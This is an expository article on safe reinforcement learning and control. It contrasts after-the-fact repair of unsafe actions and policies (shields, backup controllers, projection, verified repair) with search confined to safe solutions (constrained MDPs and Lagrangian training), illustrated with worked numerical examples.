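# Repairing unsafe solutions versus searching only among safe ones

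## Two ways to make a solution safe

In reinforcement learning and automated planning, designers can make a system obey a safety rule in two broad ways. They can look for the best solution while ignoring the rule and then correct its unsafe parts, or they can search only among solutions that satisfy the rule. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the same choice in control engineering. Once engineers have worked out a set of states that a machine need never leave, they can add that set to the control problem as a constraint, or they can use it to build a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes it if it is unsafe.

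Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a car's position and speed. It takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. A planner pursues the same goal by using a model of the environment to compare courses of action. A policy trained for reward alone, with no safety rule in the training, is called an unconstrained policy, and it isn't guaranteed to be safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that the agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn what they do, and that even a trained agent may choose an unsafe action.

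### A car and a wall

A safety constraint must rule out states from which failure is unavoidable, as well as the failures themselves. For a car driving towards a wall, a rule that forbids only hitting the wall applies too late. In *The region of inevitable collision* (2020), Steven LaValle imagines a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, two metres from a large wall. It has not crashed, but no steering or braking can now prevent the crash. A body that can slow down by at most one unit of speed per unit of time needs a distance of at least v²/2 to stop from speed v, so the region where a crash is unavoidable grows with the square of the speed. With brakes that take off 8 metres per second every second, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and about 48 metres from 100. At 100 kilometres an hour and 40 metres from the wall, the car can no longer stop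 in time, although it has not yet broken the rule.

Such states have names in several fields. In robotics, *Inevitable collision states* defines them as states from which the robot eventually collides with a fixed or moving obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses "unsafe" only for the failure itself and "dangerous" for states from which the environment can force a failure no matter what the agent does. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats the gap between these two categories as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control and extends it to conversation, using the example of a hypothetical chatbot that should specify a microwave-safe bowl in its advice before anything has gone wrong.

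Removing the doomed states leaves an invariant safe set, a set of states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system safe forever. The car is inside this set as long as its distance to the wall is at least its stopping distance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as safe in a given state if every state it could lead to is inside the largest such set. The car may therefore accelerate when it is far from the wall, but at the edge of the set its only safe action is full braking.

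Looking ahead in this way can forbid actions that seem harmless. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018), which introduced shields to reinforcement learning, gives the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once the inflow valve is open, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and it may let in 2 litres a second while nothing flows out. The controller therefore must not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, even if the tank still has room.

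### Where a safety rule can act

A designer can leave training unchanged and make the finished policy safe afterwards. Policy repair changes the policy to remove unsafe behaviour found in it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) starts from a trained controller that fails a formal safety check and looks for a change that lets it pass. This is hard because the necessary change may lie several steps before the violation that revealed the problem. In the car example, the crash happens at the wall, but the mistake was failing to brake some 48 metres earlier. A designer who prefers not to change the policy can instead put a safety filter in front of it at deployment.

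The filter can also check the policy's actions before they are carried out while the policy is still learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as a way to block unsafe actions while keeping the learning algorithm mostly unchanged. A filter computed from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment is called a shield. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes two ways a filter can handle an unsafe action. Action replacement swaps it for a backup action or another action known to be safe, such as an emergency stop. Action projection changes it to the nearest safe action, which for the car means easing off the accelerator just enough to be safe.

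The safety rule can also go in the training objective. The crudest version subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that a hand-written reward can overlook some detail and leave a loophole that leads to unsafe behaviour. A constrained MDP (Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a sequence of decisions) keeps safety cost separate from reward. The agent maximises J(π), the expected total reward of policy π, subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) is the expected total safety cost and d is a budget. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual way to solve this is to maximise reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier.

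The budget in a constrained MDP limits the average cost, so it can still allow catastrophic failures. If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, then, ignoring discounting, the expected cost is the probability of a crash, and a budget of 0.01 allows one crash in a hundred drives. Oh and colleagues reject this formulation for safety-critical systems and require the probability of failure to be exactly zero.

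Finally, the designer can remove unsafe options before the policy picks one, as action masking does. Suppose a policy would accelerate with probability 0.5, coast with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.2, and accelerating is unsafe. The mask sets the probability of accelerating to zero and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Similarly, a planner's optimisation problem can include the invariant safe set as a constraint, so that no plan that leaves the set is a solution.

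Policy repair belongs to the approach that corrects a solution after finding it. Masking and constrained objectives belong to the approach that searches among safe solutions, though a constrained objective only requires the final policy to be safe, and the agent may go through many unsafe policies during training. A filter that runs during training doesn't fit neatly into either approach, and a small calculation helps show why.

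### An example with two variables

Let an action consist of two numbers, a₁ and a₂: say, the power in kilowatts that a controller sends to two machines on one circuit. Each machine works best at 2 kilowatts, and a shortfall at the second does nine times as much damage as the same shortfall at the first. The circuit carries at most 2 kilowatts in all. The problem is to maximise

f(a₁, a₂) = −(a₁ − 2)² − 9(a₂ − 2)², subject to a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2.

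Without the limit, the best action is (2, 2), which scores 0 but is unsafe because it draws 4 kilowatts. Action projection moves it to the nearest point that respects the limit. The shortest path to the line a₁ + a₂ = 2 subtracts the same amount from both numbers, so the result is (1, 1), with a score of −1 − 9 = −10.

Searching inside the limit gives a different answer. With a price λ on each kilowatt drawn, the quantity to maximise is f(a₁, a₂) − λ(a₁ + a₂ − 2). Setting its two derivatives to zero gives

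a₁ = 2 − λ/2 and a₂ = 2 − λ/18.

The machines then draw a total of 4 − 5λ/9, which equals 2 when λ = 3.6. The best safe action is therefore (0.2, 1.8), which scores −3.24 − 0.36 = −3.6. Nearly all of the cut falls on the first machine, because reducing its draw lowers the score less.

If λ is below 3.6, the solution exceeds the power limit, and if λ is above 3.6, it leaves usable power idle. At λ = 2, for example, the same formulas give (1, 1.89), which draws 2.89 kilowatts and exceeds the limit by about 0.89. The right value is not known in advance, so training algorithms raise λ while the solution exceeds the limit and lower it when there is slack.

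| How the action arises | Action | Total power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Replacement: switch both machines off | (0, 0) | 0 | −40 |
| Projection of (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 2 | −10 |
| Price λ = 2 | (1, 1.89) | 2.89 | −1.11 |
| Best action within the limit | (0.2, 1.8) | 2 | −3.6 |

The gap between −10 and −3.6 arises because projection measures distance equally in both directions while the score does not, so it is not a general measure of how much repair lowers the score. If both machines suffered equally from a shortfall, the nearest safe action and the best safe action would both be (1, 1). But a filter usually has no access to the score. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats this separation as part of the design, since the safety specification is independent of the agent's goal. As a result, the nearest safe action can be a poor one.

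### Filters that run during training

Now suppose the projection is in place from the start of training and the agent receives the score of the action the controller carries out. Proposing (2, 2) earns −10. Proposing (1.2, 2.8) earns −3.6, because projection takes 1 off each number and the controller carries out (0.2, 1.8). An agent that learns well from these scores will end up making a proposal like the second, and the controller will carry out the best safe action.

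Oh and colleagues describe this arrangement as a filtered MDP, or a "bubble-wrapped" environment. If φ(s, a) is the action the filter lets through when the agent proposes a in state s, then the agent in effect learns in a new environment where a has the consequences and reward of φ(s, a). Each correction is a repair, but over the whole of training the agent searches only among safe solutions, because every action it proposes leads to a safe outcome. Oh and colleagues prove that, if the filter intervenes only when necessary, the best policy in the filtered environment performs as well through the filter as the best policy that never breaks the rule.

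Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, frame the ambiguity as whether the projection belongs to the environment or to the policy. They show that the best achievable value is the same either way, although some learning algorithms behave differently in the two cases.

The safety of the policy by itself does depend on the boundary. The proposal (1.2, 2.8) draws 4 kilowatts, as much as the unconstrained optimum, so without the filter the controller overloads the circuit. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this consequence. Because the shield turns every unsafe choice into a safe one, the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe choices, and the shield has to stay on after training. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) treats this as a defect and trains the policy to behave safely without the filter. The policy and the filter together thus result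 from a search among safe solutions, but the policy alone may need repair as much as one trained with no rule.

### Three standards of comparison

Reliability is how well the actual system follows the safety rule during and after training. Krasowski and colleagues sort methods by how strongly they ensure safety: soft constraints encourage it without a guarantee, probabilistic guarantees leave occasional violations possible, and hard guarantees rule them out. Even a hard guarantee holds only if the model behind it is right. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. In the example, (1, 1) and (0.2, 1.8) are both exactly at the limit. If the circuit can really carry only 1.9 kilowatts, both overload it by 0.1 kilowatts, regardless of which method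 produced them.

Exploitability is how much an opponent or an optimiser can gain by targeting the weaknesses of a policy or a safeguard. It needs its own standard because a system can have a good record in ordinary use and still fail badly under pressure. Suppose the safety check has a hole and wrongly passes (1, 2), which draws 3 kilowatts. If a policy that finished training before the check existed proposes (2, 2), the check catches it and a backup action replaces it, so the hole does no harm. An optimiser that trains against the check will tend to find (1, 2), because that action scores −1, which is 2.6 higher than the −3.6 of the best truly safe action. The optimiser can find the hole whether the check sits in a filter or in the constraints of a search, if training lets it try enough actions.

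Disclosure is how much an approach lets its designers learn about the dangerous options that the system would otherwise take. Projection can hide how far a proposal exceeded the limit from anyone who sees only the executed action. For example, the proposals (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (3, 3) exceed the limit by 1, 2 and 4 kilowatts, but all three become (1, 1) and score −10. Markgraf and colleagues prove that when the set of safe actions is convex (has no dents or holes), all unsafe actions that lie straight out from the same point on its boundary are projected to that point and lead to the same next state and reward. They call this action aliasing.

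The information is lost only if nobody keeps the proposals. A common remedy, which Markgraf and colleagues analyse, subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. The squared distances for the three proposals are 0.5, 2 and 8, so the agent receives a different penalty for each, and a designer who logs the distances can also tell the proposals apart. A designer can also record the intervention rate, the share of steps on which the filter changes the proposed action.

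A search confined to the safe set returns (0.2, 1.8) and the multiplier 3.6. The multiplier shows that the limit is reducing the reward, and that raising the limit from 2 to 2.1 kilowatts would improve the score by about 0.35. The search does not show that an unrestrained optimiser would have chosen (2, 2). Designers can recover some of that information. *Learn With Imagination* does this by tracking "imaginary" violations, which are those that would have occurred without the filter.

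## How unsafe actions and policies are repaired

A method that repairs actions has to decide whether a proposed action is safe and, if it isn't, what the system should do instead. The first decision is harder, because an action is safe only if the system can still stay safe afterwards. A shield computes in advance which actions are safe in every state of a simplified model. Backup controllers and predictive filters check actions during operation by simulating what would happen next, while barrier filters avoid the simulation by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink. Designers can also repair a finished policy offline by searching it for faults and changing the policy itself.

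### Shields

To build a shield, designers first write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds at every step, and X p means that p holds at the next step. For the water tank described earlier, Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule as four conditions that must all hold:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
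- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The first two conditions keep the tank from running dry or overflowing. A step lasts one second, so the third condition means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. Under the fourth, a valve that has just opened must likewise stay open for two more seconds. A standard shield can enforce only rules whose violation becomes visible within a finite time, such as a rule against overflow. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a rule requiring a drone to eventually reach its destination does not qualify, because a drone that is still flying might yet arrive.

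Software then translates the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks what the rule depends on, such as how long the valve has been open. Any step that breaks the rule sends the automaton to an error state.

The designers also need a model of the environment. It can be coarse, as long as it allows for everything the real environment might do. For the tank, they need to know that between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second and that between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. They don't need to know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because that doesn't affect the safety rule. The agent has to learn it.

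The next step combines the automaton and the model into a game, which has 602 states in the tank example. The controller picks valve settings, and an imagined opponent picks any water level that the model permits. The controller wins if it avoids the error states forever. An algorithm works backwards to find the states from which the controller can win. It starts a list with the error states, then adds every state where, whichever available action the controller takes, the opponent has a reply that leads to a state on the list. It repeats this until no more states can be added. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the procedure with a drone flying among buildings in a south-west wind. On one square, the wind could push the drone into a building whether it flew north or east, so the first pass adds that square to the list. Later passes add squares from which the wind can force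 a crash in two or three steps.

The states that never join the list form the winning region, which is the largest invariant safe set of the abstract model. The shield lets an action through if every possible outcome stays in this region, and overrides it otherwise. The tank's shield stops the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds and 3 litres could drain away in that time.

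The replacement can be any fixed action known to be safe. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a less disruptive option, in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. The same computation can also list the safe actions before the agent chooses, an approach called action masking.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded system always obeys the rule and that the shield always has an action to allow. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible: it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, allowing it would create a real chance of a violation. Both proofs assume that the model covers the real environment's behaviour. In the game, an observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the controller, so the guarantee no longer holds if the tank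 ever fills faster than 2 litres a second. For a system that ends up outside the winning region, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a predefined fallback, such as braking or landing.

The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game, which can be enormous. Current methods handle models with billions of states, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that real applications may need far more. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the shield's work during operation by combining shielding with verification of the policy. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), the method checks the neural network first and activates the shield only in the regions where the check finds unsafe behaviour.

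### Shields that tolerate some risk

A shield that plans for the worst case becomes useless if the worst case is always a disaster. If any sensor might fail at any moment, no action is absolutely safe. A probabilistic shield therefore uses a model that includes the probability of each outcome, and it blocks an action only if the risk is too high. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

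risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each one, and p is the lowest probability of failure within the remaining h − 1 steps that any policy could achieve from there. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state where the best policy fails 1 per cent of the time, and with probability 0.1 to a state where even the best policy fails half the time. Its risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks it.

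The horizon h is usually finite, because over unlimited time even a tiny risk at each step adds up to near-certain failure. Designers can set h to the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

When every action in a state exceeds the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the least risky ones. An earlier design by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoids the problem by comparing each action with the safest one available, which is always allowed. It allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, so δ = 0.5 permits up to twice the minimum risk. The two designs can give very different results. With δ = 0.5, if the safest action has a risk of 20 per cent, the relative rule also allows one with a risk of 40 per cent. If the safest action has a risk of 0.1 per cent, the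 relative rule blocks one with a risk of 0.3 per cent, which a fixed threshold of 5 per cent would allow.

A probabilistic shield needs more knowledge than an absolute one because someone has to supply the probabilities. Jansen and colleagues estimate them by counting how often the other agents make each move in small practice environments. They keep the model manageable by leaving out everything that affects only the reward. In their experiments, which include the arcade game Pac-Man, the resulting models are at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than full ones.

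The guarantee is also weaker than the threshold suggests, because the shield checks each decision separately. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the total risk over four steps must not exceed 0.1. A policy can take a risky action B once and still meet this limit. But the shield allows B again at every step, because the agent could still act safely afterwards. If each use of B carried a 10 per cent chance of failure, an agent that took it four times would fail with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. A shield that tracked earlier risks could prevent this, but the paper notes that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

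When no model exists, designers can try to build the shield from data. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) estimate a set of states from which some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Their method still needs an initial safe set and a known list of features on which the transition probabilities depend linearly. Their statistical guarantee applies to a set fixed before it is tested on the data. If the system keeps enlarging its shield with the same data, as it would in practice, the guarantee no longer follows without a further argument.

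### Backup controllers

A shield's table of safe states is impractical for a robot with many joints and continuous positions and speeds. A backup controller is a simple controller, such as one that stops a car, and requires much less computation. The system switches to it whenever the policy proposes an action that fails a test.

Krasowski and colleagues describe the test as a forward prediction. The filter simulates the proposed action for one step, then a sequence of further actions, which the backup controller can supply. The action passes if every predicted state is safe and the last one lies in a safe terminal set, where the system can stay indefinitely. For a car approaching a wall, the terminal set contains the states in which the car is stationary and has not reached the wall.

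For example, a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and has 14 metres in which to stop. Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, and a filter checks the policy's proposed action ten times a second. The policy first proposes accelerating by 2 metres per second every second. The car would cover 1.4 metres in the next tenth of a second and then need 12.4 metres to stop. The total of 13.8 metres is less than 14, so the filter allows the car to accelerate. At the next step, the car has 12.6 metres left and the policy proposes coasting. Coasting would use another 1.4 metres, and the car would still need 12.4 metres to stop. That total of 13.8 metres is more than the 12.6 left, so the backup controller brakes instead and stops the car with about 20 centimetres to spare.

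The car can stop because the filter checked this braking manoeuvre one step earlier. The filter accepts a new action only if a safe fallback plan will exist afterwards. By induction, the system always has a verified plan, provided it starts in a state where one exists.

The prediction must also cover everything that could happen. If the brakes are slightly worn or the speedometer is slightly wrong, simulating a single trajectory doesn't prove that an action is safe. Provably safe versions therefore predict a set of possible states at each step that accounts for all model errors and disturbances. Designers can do this only if they can bound those errors. In traffic, they may also have to weaken the safety rule, because no controller can prevent another driver from hitting a stationary car. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often exclude collisions that other road users cause.

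Hashimoto and colleagues argue that for many physical systems it is unrealistic to assume that a recovery controller or an emergency action exists. A car can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its designers would need a different terminal set, such as a holding pattern.

If the filter can compute the full set of safe actions quickly enough, it can also replace an unsafe action with a random safe one. This exposes the agent to a wider range of actions during training, whereas a backup controller keeps repeating the same emergency manoeuvre.

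### Action projection

Action projection keeps as much of the policy's intention as it can. Given a proposed action a, the filter solves

minimise dist(a, â) over all actions â that are safe in state s,

where dist measures how far apart two actions are. The problem must always have a solution, and the distance has to mean something. Accelerating at 2 and at 3 metres per second per second are close to each other, but there may be no sensible distance between "turn left" and "pick up the parcel". The main difficulty is to describe the safe actions in a form that an optimiser can handle many times a second. The two most common ways are barrier functions and predictive filters.

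**Barrier functions.** A control barrier function h assigns each state a safety margin, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it, so it never falls below zero.

For the car, a suitable margin is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance: h = d − v²/16, with d in metres and v in metres per second. If u is the acceleration, the margin changes at the rate −v(1 + u/8), and the condition becomes

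u ≤ 8(αh/v − 1).

At 20 metres per second the stopping distance is 25 metres. With α = 1 and the wall 45 metres away, the margin is 20 metres and the limit on u is 0, so the car may coast but not accelerate. The limit falls to −4 (half braking) at 35 metres and to −8 (full braking) at 25 metres. If the proposed acceleration is above the limit, the projection reduces it to the limit.

This barrier filter intervenes earlier than a backup controller, which would still let the car coast at 35 metres. A larger α makes its corrections later and more abrupt. With α = 2, for example, the limit at 35 metres rises from −4 to 0, which allows coasting.

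The condition is easy to enforce when the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as u does here. With a single linear constraint there is even a closed formula, and Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, use it to correct the torques that a policy sends to a robot arm. If the constraint is b·a ≤ c, the corrected action is

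a* = a − max(0, b·a − c) b / ‖b‖².

In the example of the two machines, b = (1, 1) and c = 2. The proposal (2, 2) exceeds the limit by 2. Dividing this excess by ‖b‖² = 2 gives 1, so we subtract 1 from each number and get (1, 1), as before.

The formula fails when b = 0, because the available torques then cannot affect the safety condition. The arm is safe in that case only if its own motion satisfies the condition. Cirrincione and Fagiolini show that for their arm, b = 0 across a whole surface of states, not just at an isolated point. They prove that a correction always exists if the arm's own motion satisfies the condition on that surface. They also learn the function from which b and c are derived, and their model of the arm is partly learned, so their stability result under model error depends on how large that error is.

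Finding h is the harder problem in general. The stopping-distance formula works for a car driving in a straight line, but Krasowski and colleagues note that good barrier functions are difficult to find, especially among moving obstacles. The filter keeps the system in the safe set if h is correct, the dynamics are known and disturbances are bounded. An error in h can make the filter enforce the wrong limit, even when the filter itself works correctly.

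At each step, a predictive filter searches for a plan of L actions in which the model predicts that every state along the way is safe, every action is physically possible, and the last state lies in a safe terminal set. Among all such plans, it picks one whose first action is as close as possible to the action the policy proposed. It carries out only that first action and then searches again. This method doesn't need a formula for the margin.

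Without the terminal condition, the filter could accept a plan that is safe for L steps but leads to a crash on the next one. The condition also means that plans must be long enough to reach the terminal set. A car at 20 metres per second needs 2.5 seconds to stop. If plans cover only 2 seconds and the terminal set consists of standing still, no plan will satisfy the condition, however far away the wall is.

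The optimisation can also fail because of a disturbance or a lack of computing time. The filter then follows the rest of the last plan it found until the system reaches the terminal set or the filter can solve the problem again. This stored plan serves as the backup controller, but is tailored to the situation. As with backup controllers, the guarantee depends on the model. It also depends on the terminal set staying safe. When obstacles move, the terminal set may change over time, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to preserve the guarantee then.

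### Recording a corrected action

When a filter changes an action during training, the learning algorithm could record the action the agent proposed or the one the filter executed. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four choices for what to record. Suppose the agent in the two-machine example proposes (2, 2), the filter executes (1, 1), and the score is −10. The optional penalty is again the squared distance between the two actions, here 2.

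| Choice | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | (2, 2) | −10 |
| Proposed action with penalty | (2, 2) | −12 |
| Executed action | (1, 1) | −10 |
| Penalised proposal and executed action | (2, 2) and (1, 1) | −12 and −10 |

Recording the proposed action treats the filter as part of the environment. This suits on-policy algorithms, which are designed for data from the policy they are currently improving. However, the reward does not favor a safe proposal over an unsafe one that leads to the same result. For example, proposing (0.2, 1.8) or (1.2, 2.8) earns −3.6 either way.

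A penalty breaks this tie. The unsafe proposal now earns −3.6 − 2 = −5.6, so the agent does best by proposing the safe action itself. It then relies less on the filter but may still need it. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

Recording the executed action accurately shows what (1, 1) does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* favours this because otherwise the filter obscures which actions lead to which rewards. However, the record contains nothing about (2, 2), and its action didn't come from the policy. Off-policy algorithms handle such actions better than on-policy ones because they can learn from other agents' behaviour. The last option is to store both records, so that the agent learns about the unsafe proposal as well as its replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues extend this to the variant where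 the agent submits a ranked list of actions. If every action on the list is unsafe, the algorithm can update its estimates for all of them and for the replacement from a single step.

### Repairing a finished policy

Policy repair tries to remove a policy's faults, whereas a filter leaves them in place and has to catch them every time. The basic procedure is a loop that looks for a situation in which the policy breaks the rule, changes the policy to behave safely there, and checks again.

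*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) describes the loop formally. A counterexample is a starting state from which the policy eventually reaches an unsafe state. After each search, the algorithm adds the new counterexamples to a list and looks for policy weights that maximise the reward while keeping the system safe from every starting state on the list. A falsifier finds real counterexamples but can miss some, so finding none proves little. A complete verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, the policy is safe. However, the loop may never end, because each repair can produce a new counterexample.

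A fault can appear many steps after its cause, so the algorithm would have to simulate the whole run again to learn whether a small change to the weights helps. Training gradients also tend to become extremely large over long runs. Boetius and Leue therefore train a safety critic, a network that predicts the smallest safety margin the system will have between now and the end of the run. For the car, that could be the closest it will come to the wall. The critic can be wrong too, so the algorithm repairs it alongside the policy.

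The repair process can loop forever. After the first repair, the critic learns about the new policy and may stop detecting what was wrong with the old one. The policy can then return to its original weights without the critic flagging them, and the cycle starts again. Keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data avoids this particular loop. Boetius and Leue left experimental testing of their method to future work.

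A verifier needs a model of the system, but Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, repair policies when the dynamics are unknown and the system can only be run and observed. They start with a policy and a barrier function that an earlier method has trained together. A monitor checks whether each observed state violates the safety rule or the barrier function's own conditions. Without equations of motion, it estimates how fast the barrier function's value is changing from two successive observations. The second check can raise an alarm before the safety rule is broken, for example while a car is speeding towards a wall. A more elaborate monitor estimates how much time remains until a violation.

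The algorithm adds the flagged states to the training data, retrains both networks and repeats this until the monitor raises no more alarms. The repairs increased the share of safe runs on two simulated control tasks. The algorithm can't guarantee safety, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because the monitor checks only the states that the system visits.

#### Why a repair can create new faults

The weights of a neural network affect its behaviour in many states at once. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, give the example of a care robot that must reach a patient's bed quickly when an alarm sounds. It succeeds from everywhere except the kitchen. After engineers adjust the weights so that it also succeeds from the kitchen, it fails from the living room. There may be no weights that work for every starting point, in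 which case a method that has to repair all of them will fail.

Their own method gives priority to preserving behaviour that already works. It divides the starting states into regions and uses a verifier to find those where the controller provably succeeds. It then changes the controller's weights at random, keeping most changes that help the failing regions, while a barrier term in the objective protects the verified ones. Finally, it runs the verifier again. In tests on a simulated underwater vehicle and on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the verified regions remained verified. The method repaired 81.4 per cent of the failing regions for the vehicle but only 23.5 per cent for the car.

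A repair confined to one spot avoids this interference between states, but it can lead the system into situations where nobody has checked what the policy does. For example, a robot that now turns right where it used to turn left enters places it never visited before. Two local repairs can also conflict if one fault requires braking and another requires accelerating in what the controller treats as the same state.

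*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* deals with both problems for a special type of controller, which divides the state space into finitely many cells and takes one action in each. The method, ReachECO, works as follows:

1. A verifier computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, two steps and so on.
2. If this set touches an unsafe state, the algorithm looks for a different action in the last cell before the violation. If no action there helps, it goes back one step and looks for an action that allows a safe continuation one step longer.
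3. A solver assigns one action to each cell so that all the repairs found so far hold together, and tries to stay close to the original controller. If two repairs conflict, the algorithm goes back further to find an alternative.
4. Verification resumes from the earliest step that the change could affect.

The new actions go into a patch that leaves the controller unchanged in all other cells. Any repaired controller that ReachECO returns is provably safe over the verified period, and in some cases forever. The procedure always stops, but sometimes without finding a repair. If it tries every possible action, it will find a repair if there is one that the verifier could confirm.

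In a simulated cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in about 19 seconds each, using only the information that a collision was unsafe. When it was also given the exact set of states from which a collision was unavoidable, it took about 2 seconds and changed the controller's action in 8 per cent of cases. Retraining the same kind of controller on the faults with the same information also produced a verified controller, but changed the action in 97 per cent of cases. Without that information, another 200,000 steps of ordinary training with a safety-based reward left some unsafe behaviour in every controller, and the reward fell substantially in some runs.

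In another experiment, a simulated car had avoided both obstacles in 1,000 test runs, yet the verifier reported a possible collision after three steps. The car passed verification after ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells, some of them in areas that the test runs hardly ever entered. The test runs may have missed a rare fault, or there may have been no fault, because the verifier is designed to overestimate where the car could go.

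A guarantee this strong requires a model of the dynamics that the verifier can use and a controller built from cells. The test systems have few dimensions, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* names scaling to larger ones as the most important remaining challenge. The repair resembles a shield that is built into the controller and acts only in a few places, so the deployed system needs no backup controller or safety calculations while it runs.

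## How search is confined to safe solutions

Designers can make safety part of the training problem instead of correcting the policy afterwards. They usually do this with a constrained Markov decision process (MDP), which limits the policy's expected total cost, J_C(π), to at most d. Many training methods meet this limit only after they converge. Others try to keep the agent safe at every step, which requires smaller updates or more knowledge of the environment.

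### A budget on expected cost

Suppose an agent can follow one of two policies. The safe one has a reward and cost of 0, the risky one has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and the cost budget is 0.1. Always following the risky policy would exceed the budget. But if the agent follows it with probability p and the safe policy otherwise, the expected reward is 10p and the expected cost is p. The best choice within the budget is therefore p = 0.1, which gives an expected reward of 1.

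If the agent had to commit to one of the two policies, it could get a reward of only 0. Kushwaha and colleagues note that this is why the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to be random. With the random policy, on average, nine runs in ten have no cost and one has a cost of ten times the budget.

When the environment has few states and a known model, linear programming can find the best mixture. The unknowns, x(s, a), are the discounted shares of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so the budget is a linear constraint. Further equations keep the shares consistent with how the environment moves between states. Controlling a robot with a neural network involves far too many states for this method, so designers use Lagrange multipliers instead.

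### Training with a price on cost

The Lagrangian combines the reward and the budget in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose an opponent picks λ after seeing the policy and wants L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can make L as negative as they like by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, they can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J(π). Maximising L against this opponent therefore gives the best policy within the budget.

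Training reverses the order. It fixes λ and improves the policy on the adjusted reward r − λc, where r and c are the reward and cost of a single step. Then it changes λ. The derivative of L with respect to λ is d − J_C, so a small step that lowers L is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where J_C is now the measured cost and η is the step size. Duality theorems state when the reversed order gives the same answer.

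*SGPC* (2026) describes the usual implementation for neural networks. A reward critic network estimates how much reward will follow an action, and a cost critic network estimates how much cost. The policy learns to choose actions with a high value of estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost. Researchers have added this method to most standard learning algorithms, producing variants such as PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian.

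In the example with two policies, the Lagrangian is

L = 10p − λ(p − 0.1) = (10 − λ)p + 0.1λ.

The agent does best with p = 1 when λ is below 10 and with p = 0 when λ is above 10. At exactly 10, every value of p is equally good, so even the correct value of λ gives the agent no reason to choose p = 0.1.

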